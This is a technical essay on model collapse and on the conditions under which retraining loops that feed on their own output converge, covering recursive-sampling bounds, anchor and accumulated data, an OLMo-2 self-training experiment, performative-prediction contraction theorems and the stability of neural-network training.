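Rare items usually disappear first, and an item that drops out of the samples cannot return, because the next model gives it zero probability. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that an item that appeared *λ* times in the original data survives *k* rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−*λ*/*k*). An item that appeared 1,000 times is therefore almost certain to survive 100 rounds. If it appeared only 10 times, the lower bound on its chance of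 surviving 100 rounds is about 10 per cent.

This loop converges even though it is not a contraction. Eventually one item has all the probability, and which item that is depends on chance. Suresh and colleagues show that if a coin starts with a 20 per cent chance of heads, it ends up always landing tails in 80 per cent of runs and always landing heads in the other 20 per cent. Two runs from the same coin can therefore end at opposite extremes, whereas all runs of a contraction converge to the same point.

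Something similar happens to a Gaussian (a bell curve) if each round draws *n* numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. The usual estimate of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is correct on average, so the expected variance never changes, but the standard deviation tends to zero with probability 1. This is because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors usually shrinks a number. For example, a rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original. The average stays the same because a few runs have very large variances.

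If the standard deviation starts at *σ*₀ and is *σ*ₖ after *k* rounds, the bound that Suresh and colleagues prove is

Pr(*σ*ₖ > *ε*) ≤ (*σ*₀/*ε*) × e^(−*k*/(4*n* − 1)).

With 100 samples per round, at least 99 per cent of runs have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,760 rounds. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that Gaussians in several dimensions also collapse, and that more samples slow the collapse.

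The Gaussian loop does not contract either. The mean moves randomly until the standard deviation is too small for new samples to move it, so its final position depends on chance and on where it started. If two runs start with the same standard deviation and with means 5 apart, and use the same random draws, their means stay 5 apart.

A closed loop can keep some of its diversity by generating more samples in each round than in the last. If the number of samples *N* grows as 4, 9, 16, 25, …, the expected share of diversity remaining is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which tends to ½ instead of 0. This requires more and more computation but no outside information. However, it only slows the loss of diversity and gives each new model nothing that the previous one lacked.

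Neural networks do not copy frequencies exactly. Gilestro ran small networks through the same kind of loop. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they collapsed more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator favoured its most common images and collapsed faster. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses) and within fifteen rounds was producing only one.

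Researchers call this loss of diversity and accuracy model collapse. The term covers several effects that can occur separately. For example, a network that spreads probability too widely can still produce every kind of item but in badly wrong proportions. Gilestro therefore measured collapse in such networks by their divergence from the true distribution.

### Adding a share of outside data

Now suppose that a share *a* of the training data in each round comes from an outside distribution *P*, such as human writing, and the rest comes from the current model. With perfect training, the successor is the mixture

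*Q*ₜ₊₁ = *aP* + (1 − *a*)*Q*ₜ.

Subtracting *P* from both sides gives

*Q*ₜ₊₁ − *P* = (1 − *a*)(*Q*ₜ − *P*).

Each round multiplies the model's distance to *P* by 1 − *a*. It also multiplies the distance between any two models in the same loop by 1 − *a*, so the map is a contraction with *P* as its fixed point. If *a* is 0.1, 90% of the initial distance is gone after 22 rounds.

Here the loop contracts only because of the outside data, but the fixed-point argument needs a loop that contracts without them. The outside data also set the endpoint, so a model that started out more capable than *P* would get worse.

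The outside data can be a fixed set that every round reuses, called anchor data. Anchor data are part of *s*₀, so a loop that uses them is still closed, and it contracts towards their distribution. Bertrand and colleagues prove a related stability result for more realistic models, if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough.

The share of outside data can also change from round to round. The initial error is then multiplied by 1 − *a*₀, then by 1 − *a*₁, and so on. Zenil and colleagues work out two schedules in which the share tends to zero:

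| Share of outside data in round *t* | Error left after 1 round | After 9 rounds | After 99 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(*t* + 2) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1/(*t* + 2)² | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5 |

In the first schedule, the factors are ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on. Their product after *t* rounds is 1/(*t* + 1), because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. In the second, the product is (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)), so the error never falls below half its initial value. The results differ because the shares in the first schedule add up to infinity, like the harmonic series, while those in the second have a finite sum. The first schedule converges even though no single contraction factor below 1 covers every round, since its factors approach 1.

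These schedules contradict a claim in an early 2026 version of the same paper that a model must degenerate if the share of outside data in its training tends to zero. The current version withdraws that condition as one of "two formulations that are too strong". It also rejects the idea that entropy must fall by a fixed amount each round, since a model that already gives nearly all its probability to one output has almost no entropy left to lose.

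Zenil and colleagues replace the old condition with two that together guarantee convergence to *P* when samples are finite. The shares must add up to infinity, and *N* × *a*, the expected number of outside samples per round, must grow without limit. For example, a share of 1/(*t* + 2) works if the total sample in round *t* is (*t* + 2)². They now argue more broadly that matching a model's own distribution "is not itself an improvement operator". The correction matters for loops that still receive some outside data. In a loop that trains only on its own output, the share is zero in every round, so neither condition can hold.

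Gilestro calculates that if each round of training uses a fixed number *m* of outside samples and many more from the model, diversity settles at about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the diversity in the outside source. One outside sample per round preserves about two thirds of that diversity and ten preserve about 95 per cent, however many samples the model adds. The shortfall disappears only if *m* keeps growing, which supports the newer condition.

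Rare items can still disappear without much change in overall diversity. An item that makes up one in ten thousand of the outside data has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing among 10,000 outside samples. Even if it does appear, it can be lost in the next round.

### Replacing old data and accumulating it

In most of these calculations, each round discards the previous round's data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. In each round, a model generated a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained a fresh model either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original.

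When new stories replaced old ones, error on held-out stories rose from round to round for every model and sampling temperature. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. Larger training sets did not fully explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but wholly synthetic sets still got worse, though more slowly. Accumulation worked less well for an image generator trained on faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

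A loop that estimates a single average shows why accumulation helps. Suppose that each batch of data misses the average it came from by a random error of the same typical size. If new batches replace old ones, every error passes on in full, and the expected squared error after 100 rounds is 100 times that of the first fit. If the batches accumulate, batch *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data. It shifts the overall average by only 1/*i* of its own error, which adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The total is then

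1 + ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) reports the same limit for linear regression, relative to the error of the first fit on real data. With wholly synthetic sets that grow in proportion to *i*, each round adds 1/*i* instead. The total after 100 rounds is only about 5.2, but it has no limit.

*Position* (2025), a paper that disputes common readings of model collapse, notes that the share of real data falls to zero immediately under replacement but only gradually under accumulation. The regression result is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a vanishing share must lead to degeneration. Like a loop with anchor data, an accumulating loop can be closed. But in the regression calculation, later fits are worse than the first because the synthetic batches add noise and no new measurements.

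### The OLMo-2 experiment

Much of the evidence for collapse comes from small models, and results from large ones are more mixed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale training on synthetic data does not necessarily worsen a model's predictions, although textbook-style data produced some patterns typical of collapse.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, ran several rounds of self-training on larger models. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open language models whose original training data are public. In each round, the current model generated 1 billion tokens and then trained further on them. It started each text either from nothing or from a prefix of 3 or 64 tokens from the original corpus.

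After each of three rounds, they measured the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning and the perplexity on the original corpus. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 11 means the model does as well as if it were guessing among 11 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Prefix | Average score at start | After 3 rounds | Perplexity at start | After 3 rounds |
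|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | none | 59.9 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 7 billion | 3 tokens | 59.9 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.99 |
| 7 billion | 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 12.01 |
| 13 billion | none | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.24 |
| 13 billion | 3 tokens | 65.3 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 10.07 |
| 13 billion | 64 tokens | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.12 |

No average score rose above its starting level in any round. Perplexity improved once, to 9.32 after the larger model's first round without a prefix, then worsened. The losses are small, as expected if training on a model's own output is close to the identity map and each round adds some copying error. Three rounds are too few to show whether the decline would continue or level off.

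Nakamura and colleagues also tested three filters. The smaller model generated 3 billion tokens without a prefix, and they kept the third that was most predictable to the model, the middle third or the least predictable third. After one round of training, the average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 without a filter. The first two filters avoided most or all of the loss, but none of the three raised the score above its level before training.

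To check whether the training settings had caused the poor results, they trained the same models on 1 billion tokens from OLMo-2's second-stage training corpus. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6. The larger model's stayed at 65.3, whereas one round of training on its own text had lowered it to 64.5. The smaller model could therefore improve somewhat under these settings, but the larger one only avoided a loss, even with real data.

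Lost diversity does not seem to be the main cause of the decline. The generated texts became more alike over the rounds, but Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relationship between diversity and test scores. They gave more weight to the quality of the texts. GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose the original corpus over the smaller model's unprompted text in 86 per cent of comparisons in the first round and 98 per cent in the third.

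They conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that successful self-improvement elsewhere probably depends on people who "inject external intelligence" into the pipeline. The experiment supports the first conclusion for three rounds on these models. It does not test the second, because the only filter selected texts by how predictable they were, and nothing checked whether they were correct.

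## Under what assumptions is a retraining loop proved to be a contraction?

In the calculation with a constant share of outside data, the loop contracts because part of the training data never changes. That calculation assumes that each successor matches its training data perfectly. Other theorems cover models with weights that may fit their data imperfectly. They use the two steps of each round, in which the current model gives rise to data and fitting turns those data into the next model. If gathering data multiplies the difference between two models by at most 0.5, and fitting multiplies it by at most 1.6, the whole round multiplies it by at most 0.8. Proving contraction this way requires showing that the product is below 1.

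Some letters mean different things in different papers. For example, *ε* is a sensitivity in one and an approximation error in another. Each letter has only one meaning here, so some of the notation differs from the original papers.

### Data that depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant is at high risk of default may charge them more interest, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the new outcomes, the predictions change again.

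The state *s* is the model's weights, and the distance |*s* − *s*′| is the ordinary straight-line distance. Let *T*(*s*) be the distribution of the data that arise when model *s* is in use. The same model must always give rise to the same distribution. In each round, training finds the weights with the lowest average loss on *T*(*s*). The theorem has three conditions:

- The data have sensitivity *ε*. The Wasserstein distance between *T*(*s*) and *T*(*s*′) is at most *ε* × |*s* − *s*′|.
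- The loss has smoothness *β*. Moving a data point changes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss in each weight, by at most *β* times the distance moved.
- The loss is strongly convex with constant *γ*. In every direction through the space of weights, it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola ½*γx*².

The Lipschitz constant of a round is then at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this bound is below 1, the loop is a contraction, and by Banach's theorem it converges to a unique model that retraining leaves unchanged.

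The proof compares the successors *u* and *u*′ of two models *s* and *s*′. Since *u*′ is the best fit to *T*(*s*′), the gradient at *u*′ is zero on those data. Switching to *T*(*s*) moves the data by at most *ε*|*s* − *s*′|, so the gradient at *u*′ becomes at most *βε*|*s* − *s*′|. But the best fit to *T*(*s*) is *u*, and strong convexity makes the gradient at *u*′ at least *γ*|*u* − *u*′|. Therefore

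*γ*|*u* − *u*′| ≤ *βε*|*s* − *s*′|,

and dividing by *γ* gives the factor. This short version assumes that the best fit does not lie on the boundary of the allowed weights. The full proof does not need that.

The paper's biased-coin example can serve as a toy version of the bank. The bank lends to two equally large groups and predicts a default rate of ½ + *s* for one and ½ − *s* for the other. Because of the interest it charges, the actual rates are ½ + (0.2 + 0.2*s*) and ½ − (0.2 + 0.2*s*). With squared error as the loss, retraining replaces *s* with 0.2 + 0.2*s*. Starting from 0, *s* becomes 0.2, 0.24 and then 0.248. Starting from 0.5, it becomes 0.3, 0.26 and then 0.252. Both runs approach 0.25, and the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 0.2 each round, as the theorem implies for *ε* = 0.2 and *β* = *γ* = 2.

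The fixed point is not the best model in this example. Its average squared error, at *s* = 0.25, is 0.1875, but at *s* = ⅓ the error would be about 0.1833, because more extreme predictions push the two groups further apart and make their outcomes easier to predict. Retraining does not converge to this better model because each round fits the latest data without accounting for the model's effect on it.

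Perdomo and colleagues also show that the loop may not converge if any one of the conditions fails. Without strong convexity, it may not converge even if the data depend only slightly on *s*. In their example, *s* lies between −1 and 1, the loss on a data point *y* is *y* × *s*, and the data all equal *ε* times the current *s*. If *s* is positive, the data are positive, so retraining moves *s* to −1, where the loss is lowest. The data then become negative, and retraining moves *s* to 1. The loop alternates between 1 and −1 forever, for every positive *ε*.

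The data can also be too sensitive to the prediction. Suppose the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1. No finite *ε* bounds this sensitivity, because an arbitrarily small change in a prediction near ½ can reverse the outcome.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that some loops converge no faster than the factor *εβ*/*γ* implies, so the factor can't be improved without further assumptions. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker guarantee for smooth losses that are not convex. Training can reach a model whose gradient on its own data is small, which makes the model only approximately stable.

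None of the three conditions concerns outside information. The bank's customers supply new data every round, but the theorem would also apply to a model that wrote all its own data, if the constants were small enough.

### Comparing predictions instead of weights

Strong convexity in the weights is a demanding condition for neural networks. But squared error is strongly convex in a network's prediction even when it is not convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore takes the prediction function as the state. The distance between two models is the root mean square difference between their predictions over a fixed base distribution of inputs, so two networks with different weights but identical predictions count as the same state.

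The new distance requires a stricter measure of how much the data change. Pearson's *χ*² divergence between distributions *p*′ and *p* is

*χ*²(*p*′, *p*) = Σ (*p*′(*x*) − *p*(*x*))² / *p*(*x*).

It is 0.04 if *p* is a fair coin and *p*′ lands heads 60 per cent of the time. It is infinite if something is possible under *p*′ but impossible under *p*. The theorem assumes the following:

- The *χ*² divergence between the data from any two models is at most *ν* times the squared distance between the models.
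- The mean squared difference between two models on the base distribution is at most *B* times their mean squared difference on the data that any model gives rise to.
- The loss is strongly convex in the prediction, with constant *γ*.
- The slope of the loss in the prediction never exceeds *M*.

If averaging the predictions of any two models in the class always gives another model in the class, the Lipschitz constant of a round is at most √(*Bν*) × *M*/*γ*. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed *B* from this bound by measuring differences on the data that the models give rise to.

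Networks of a fixed size generally do not meet the averaging condition, because matching the average of two networks' predictions may require a larger network. For these networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error, with a factor twice as large and an additional bound in the opposite direction to *B*. They show that the loop then approaches a neighbourhood of a fixed point, but not that any two networks move closer together. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how closely the networks can approximate the best possible predictions.

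The condition on *χ*² also excludes some loops that train on their own output. A model trained on finite samples of its own output stops producing some items. If another model still produces one of those items, the divergence between the two models' data can be infinite.

Wasserstein distance would allow for lost items, but Mofakhami and colleagues show that it does not guarantee convergence here. In their counterexample, a positive number *v* describes the model, and retraining replaces *v* with 3.75/*v*. If *v* starts at 1.5, it alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever. They can build this example with any positive sensitivity.

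They also give an example that meets their conditions. A bank rejects each application with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant *r*, and a fresh draw from the base distribution replaces each rejected application. Predictions lie between 0 and 1 − *r*. The contraction factor is (1 − *r*)/*r*, or twice that in the result for networks, so the guarantees need *r* above ½ and above ⅔ respectively. In their tests on credit records with small networks, retraining converged when *r* was 0.7 or 0.9, as the theory predicts. When *r* is 0.9, the bank rejects each application with a probability of at least 0.9 whatever the model predicts, so the loop contracts easily because the model has little influence on its next training set.

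Using older data can also help a retraining loop converge. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that training on an even mix of the last two rounds' data can converge when √*ν* × *M*/*γ* is as high as about 1.15, provided *B* is close to 1. Training on only the latest data can fail to converge when that quantity is above 1.

### Mixing real and synthetic data

Bertrand and colleagues adapted this approach to generative models. Each round trains the model on a fixed set of real data plus *λ* synthetic items for every real one, so real data makes up a share *a* = 1/(1 + *λ*) of the training set. Training stops at the locally best fit nearest to the previous weights.

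Let *s*\* be the weights that fit the real data best. The theorem assumes that the average log loss on real data is strongly convex around *s*\*, with constant *γ*. It also assumes that a constant *L* limits how much the curvature of the loss differs from one data item to another. The best model may be imperfect, and *δ* is the Wasserstein distance between its output and the real data. In its basic form, the theorem assumes unlimited samples.

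Write *g* for *λ*(1 + *Lδ*/*γ*). If *g* is below ½, then close to *s*\* a round multiplies small differences in the weights by at most

*g*/(1 − *g*),

which is below 1. A run that starts close enough to *s*\* then converges to it. With a perfect best model, *δ* is zero and the condition becomes *λ* < ½, so synthetic data must make up less than a third of the mix. An imperfect best model lowers the limit. For example, if *λ* is ¼, the factor is at most ⅓ when *δ* is zero and at most 0.6 when *Lδ*/*γ* is ½. When *Lδ*/*γ* reaches 1, there is no guarantee.

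The limit of one third comes from the proof's approximations, which bound the sizes of quantities without using their signs. A lemma in the paper's appendix gives the exact derivative of the update at *s*\*. When *δ* is zero, this derivative is *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is the synthetic share, 1 − *a*, as in the mixture calculation. An even mix of real and synthetic data therefore has a factor of ½, even though the theorem does not cover it.

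Estimating the average of a bell curve shows where the contraction comes from. If the real average is 0, the model's is *m*, and *λ* is the ratio of synthetic to real data, the next fit has an average of *λm*/(1 + *λ*). The real data pull the estimate towards 0, and the synthetic data pull it towards *m*. With more synthetic data, the average still approaches 0, but more slowly.

The theorem applies only in a neighbourhood of *s*\*, and Bertrand and colleagues do not calculate how large that neighbourhood is. Two models that start far apart might settle at different local optima, so the theorem does not support the strongest form of the fixed-point argument, in which an untrained model and a highly capable one end up in the same state.

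They tested the loop on 50,000 small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and, separately, on 70,000 images of faces (FFHQ-64). After each round, the model generated as many images as the real dataset contained. They added a fraction *λ* of these to all the real images and continued training from the previous weights. They scored the models mainly by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are statistically more like real ones.

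| Training data | EDM on CIFAR-10 | EDM on FFHQ-64 |
|---|---|---|
| All real images, plus synthetic ones | Stable for every *λ* tested from 0 to 1 | Stable for *λ* below 0.5 |
| Synthetic images only | Quality diverged from the real data | Quality diverged from the real data |

EDM is a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. The CIFAR-10 result goes beyond the theorem's guarantee, which is expected if the exact factor is smaller than the proved bound. The limit near 0.5 for faces may be a coincidence, since the researchers did not measure *L*, *δ* or *γ* for these networks. They tracked the quality of individual runs and did not check whether two different starting models moved closer together under the same loop.

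A model can change even when its FID stays stable. Over the rounds, EDM's precision (a measure of how realistic the images are) fell, while its recall (a measure of how much of the real variety they cover) rose. In a different type of model trained on CIFAR-10, precision rose.

### Correcting the synthetic data

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, add a step that corrects the synthetic data before training. If *p*ₛ is the model's distribution and *p*\* is that of the best model, an ideal correction of strength *κ* produces

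(*p*ₛ + *κp*\*)/(1 + *κ*).

A correction of strength *κ* divides the factor by 1 + *κ* and relaxes the condition from *g* < ½ to *g* < (1 + *κ*)/(2 + *κ*). A correction of strength 1 would reduce a factor of ⅓ to ⅙ and raise the limit on *g* to ⅔. As *κ* grows, the limit approaches 1, which allows a mix that is nearly half synthetic when *δ* is zero.

The ideal correction is the same as replacing a share *κ*/(1 + *κ*) of the synthetic data with output from the best model. The additional contraction therefore comes from already having the model that the loop is meant to reach, and the theorem does not show how a system could find that model by itself.

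In the experiments, Gillman and colleagues used approximate corrections. One of their models turned written descriptions into human movements, and a program in a physics simulator imitated each movement as closely as physics allowed. This could remove errors such as a foot passing through the floor. With only 64 real examples and 64 synthetic ones, the uncorrected loop got worse over 50 rounds, while the corrected loop eventually performed about as well as a model that kept training on the real examples alone.

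They also trained a model to generate handwritten digits. The correction replaced each generated digit with the nearest of 16 typical versions computed from real images. After 50 rounds with three synthetic images for every two real ones, the uncorrected model produced many illegible digits and the corrected one did not.

A simulator is a fixed rule and could be part of a closed loop from the start. But every corrected loop in these experiments also kept its real examples, so the results do not show whether the simulator could have stabilized the loop without them.

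### Training on a buffer of successes

The theorem in *Success Can Still Fail* concerns a loop in which an AI agent attempts tasks and only the records of successful attempts go into a buffer, which holds the latest *K* collections. Each round trains a new set of adjustments to the same frozen base model. A share *a* of the training data comes from a fixed set of rehearsal examples, and the rest comes from the buffer.

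The state here is the buffer, because the base is frozen and each round discards the previous adjustments, leaving only the data to carry over between rounds. Ng and Dodgson define the distance between two buffers as the largest of the Wasserstein distances between their newest collections, their second-newest collections, and so on.

Two sensitivities enter the result. The fitting sensitivity *f* is the largest factor by which fitting can turn a difference in training data into a difference between models. The collection sensitivity *c* is the largest factor by which a difference between models can become a difference in the successes they collect. If the buffers start a distance *E* apart, the training mixes are at most (1 − *a*)*E* apart, because both contain the same rehearsal data. Fitting and collecting then multiply this by at most *f* and *c*, so the new collections are at most

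(1 − *a*) × *f* × *c* × *E*

apart. The older collections stay in the buffer unchanged, so the overall distance may not fall immediately. After *K* rounds every original collection has left. If (1 − *a*)*fc* is below 1, the map that performs *K* rounds at once is therefore a contraction with that factor. A longer buffer slows convergence but does not change the condition.

In the experiments, a full buffer held about 3,000 rows of data and the rehearsal set held 500, so rehearsal made up roughly a seventh of the rows. If we take that fraction as *a*, *fc* would have to be below about 1.17, so the rehearsal set can compensate for only a little amplification in the other steps. The paper does not establish the values of *f* and *c*, or that its own training runs satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

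Selection can make *c* large. Suppose one model solves a task by method A in 1 per cent of its attempts and by method B in another 1 per cent. A second model succeeds with A in 2 per cent of attempts and with B in 1 per cent. The total variation distance between their attempts is 0.01. But half of the first model's successes use A, compared with two thirds of the second's, so the distance between their successes is about 0.17, or about 17 times as large. Ng and Dodgson suggest that this kind of amplification could occur when success is rare, though their experiments do not measure it.

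### Removing the anchor data

The real and rehearsal data in these loops are anchor data, so the loops can be closed. The fixed-point argument therefore works for them where the conditions hold. For example, near *s*\*, the loop with real and synthetic data converges to the best available imitation of the real data, and its capability converges to that of *s*\*. This leaves the question of what happens without anchor data.

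| Loop | State | Distance | Proved factor | Without anchor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data respond to the model | Weights | Straight-line | *εβ*/*γ* | Same formula |
| Data respond to the model | Predictions | Root mean square | √(*Bν*) × *M*/*γ* | Same formula |
| Real and synthetic data | Weights near *s*\* | Straight-line | *g*/(1 − *g*) | No guarantee |
| The same, with ideal correction | Weights near *s*\* | Straight-line | *g*/((1 − *g*)(1 + *κ*)) | No guarantee |
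| Buffer of successes | Latest *K* collections | Largest Wasserstein | (1 − *a*)*fc*, over *K* rounds | *fc*, over *K* rounds |

None of these theorems proves that being closed makes a loop contract. Without anchor data, *λ* is infinite, so the condition of Bertrand and colleagues fails. Their exact factor, *λ*/(1 + *λ*), tends to 1, the Lipschitz constant of perfect self-imitation. The ideal correction would still give a factor of 1/(1 + *κ*) when *δ* is zero, but only by replacing the missing data with samples from the best model.

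Bertrand and colleagues prove that when a bell curve is repeatedly fitted only to its own samples, its expected standard deviation is multiplied by a fixed factor each round, about 0.9975 with 100 samples. The whole update is still not a contraction, because two runs can keep different averages.

The formulas *εβ*/*γ* and *fc* can apply without anchor data, but then the model's own data and the fitting procedure must bring the product below 1. Perfect self-imitation cannot do this, because it leaves the distance between two models unchanged. For example, if the model is a bell curve with a fixed width and an adjustable average, and the loss is half the squared error, then *ε*, *β* and *γ* all equal 1, so *εβ*/*γ* is also 1.

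A small change to the sampling can produce contraction without outside data. Suppose each new coin learns from the previous coin's tosses at temperature 2. Each round takes the square root of the odds, which halves the distance between two coins, measured as the difference in their log odds. Every coin with both outcomes possible converges to a fair one, which erases what the original model knew. The same loop, still without outside data, doubles the distance at temperature ½ and leaves it unchanged at temperature 1.

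The training objective can also cause contraction. Perdomo and colleagues note that a quadratic penalty on the weights can make retraining converge when the loss is not strongly convex. Without such a penalty, a self-improvement loop can fail to contract. Suppose each model generates unlimited samples from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a filter keeps the higher half, and the next model's average is the average of the samples kept. Each round raises the average by about 0.8, so two runs that start from different averages stay the same distance apart, and both rise without limit.

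The loss is ½(*x* − *m*)², where *m* is the model's average. Adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared distance between *m* and the original average raises *γ* from 1 to 1.1 and leaves *ε* and *β* at 1, so the loop contracts with factor 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The model's average then levels off about 8 above its starting point. Neither the original loop nor the penalized one receives outside information, but only the penalized one has a ceiling.

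## Do large neural networks meet those assumptions?

The contraction theorems assume that a model has one best fit to its data, that this fit changes smoothly with the data, and that the data change smoothly with the model. Large neural networks do not meet the first assumption. The evidence on the other two is mixed, and depends on whether each round trains a model from scratch or fine-tunes one, and on how often the model succeeds.

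### Strong convexity

Strong convexity guarantees a unique best fit. If two settings of the weights fitted equally well, the setting halfway between them would fit better, so neither could be the best.

A network with two weights, *u* and *v*, already violates this. Suppose it multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*, and the right output always equals the input. Every pair with *uv* = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1), so the loss is flat along the curve these pairs form. The point halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is (0, 0), which gives 0 for every input. A small penalty on the size of the weights removes most of the ties but leaves two equally good fits, one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1).

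Large networks have many more symmetries of this kind because their internal units can be swapped. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) cite these symmetries, and connected regions of equally good weights, as reasons why a network can express the same function in many ways. Training can reach different good fits depending on the starting weights and the order of the data.

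The loss might still be strongly convex near the weights that training reaches. To test this, we can ask what happens to a small displacement of the weights. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the weights downhill by the slope times a learning rate *h*. In a direction where the loss has curvature *k*, each step multiplies a small displacement by 1 − *hk*. With a learning rate of 0.1, this gives:

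| Curvature | Factor per step | What happens to the displacement |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.1 | Grows |
| 0 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 5 | 0.5 | Halves |
| 20 | −1 | Changes sign, same size |
| 25 | −1.5 | Changes sign and grows |

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found directions of negative curvature in every language-model training run they tested, with models of up to 787 million parameters. One such direction is enough to rule out convexity, even locally. Lowering the learning rate *h* doesn't make the step a contraction, because 1 − *hk* is above 1 for every positive *h* when the curvature *k* is negative. The runs nevertheless stayed stable, so the curvature at one point is a poor guide to where a long run will end.

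Late training looks somewhat more like the setting the theorems assume. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter language model, then continued training from copies saved at regular intervals, using a convex quadratic approximation of the loss. With batches of 64 sequences, the approximation made halfway through training stopped predicting the fall in loss to within 10 per cent almost immediately, while the one made 90 per cent of the way through stayed that accurate for a further 8.4 per cent of the training budget.

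This is weaker support than it may seem, because Meterez and colleagues made the approximation convex by leaving out the part of the curvature that can be negative. A convex loss can also have flat directions, in which displacements don't shrink.

### Small changes in training

Training on the same data with two random seeds usually gives two different sets of weights. This doesn't by itself rule out contraction, because a loop can contract even with bounded random errors. A more relevant test compares two runs that share all their random choices but differ slightly in something else.

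Kwok and colleagues made this comparison with a small image classifier. They copied a network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both with identical randomness. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the copies reach solutions separated by a barrier, meaning the loss rises somewhere on the straight line between them. The barrier remained even after they reordered the internal units to match the two networks as closely as possible, so the networks had probably learned different functions.

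In some tests, the change had the direction of an extra training step on a different batch, so it roughly imitated a small change in the data. The same changes had much less effect when the researchers made them after only 0.5 per cent of training. Unlike in the simplest unstable systems, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially.

Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than untrained ones, which matters because most self-improvement loops fine-tune an existing model. But more pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. On two language tasks, the barriers between fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT were largest when fine-tuning began from the most heavily pre-trained version. A version of OLMo fine-tuned on school mathematics problems also became less stable with more pre-training. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model therefore makes a loop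 more likely to contract, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Abrupt learning

Models can also respond abruptly to changes in the mix of their training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested whether the models could recall facts from the biographies, such as a person's birthplace. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30 per cent of the mix, but about 80 per cent of them when biographies made up 40 per cent.

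More training did not remove the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing at a share of 20 per cent after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by using its capacity for whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity, and at some share the biographies become worth storing. In their mathematical model, the best allocation of capacity can change abruptly at that share.

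The two mixes for the larger model are at most 0.1 apart in total variation, but the resulting models differ by about 0.8 in their probability of giving a correct answer. The fit therefore amplifies the change at least eightfold on these questions. If the change were a true jump, the fit would have no finite Lipschitz constant.

Such a threshold could give a self-training loop two different endpoints. If a model recalls enough biographies to keep their share of its output above the threshold, its successor may learn them again, but if the share falls slightly below, the successor may lose nearly all of them. The experiment shows that a smooth fit is not a safe assumption, although it did not run such a loop.

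### The edge of stability

The table of factors above implies that gradient descent is stable only if the curvature stays below 2/*h* in every direction. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the largest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/*h*, then stays close to that value. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. When they lowered the learning rate, which raises the limit, the curvature began rising again until it reached the new limit.

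With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, the curvature limit is 200. At that curvature, each step multiplies a small displacement in the sharpest direction by 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1. This reverses the displacement without shrinking it, so the individual steps of training are not contractions.

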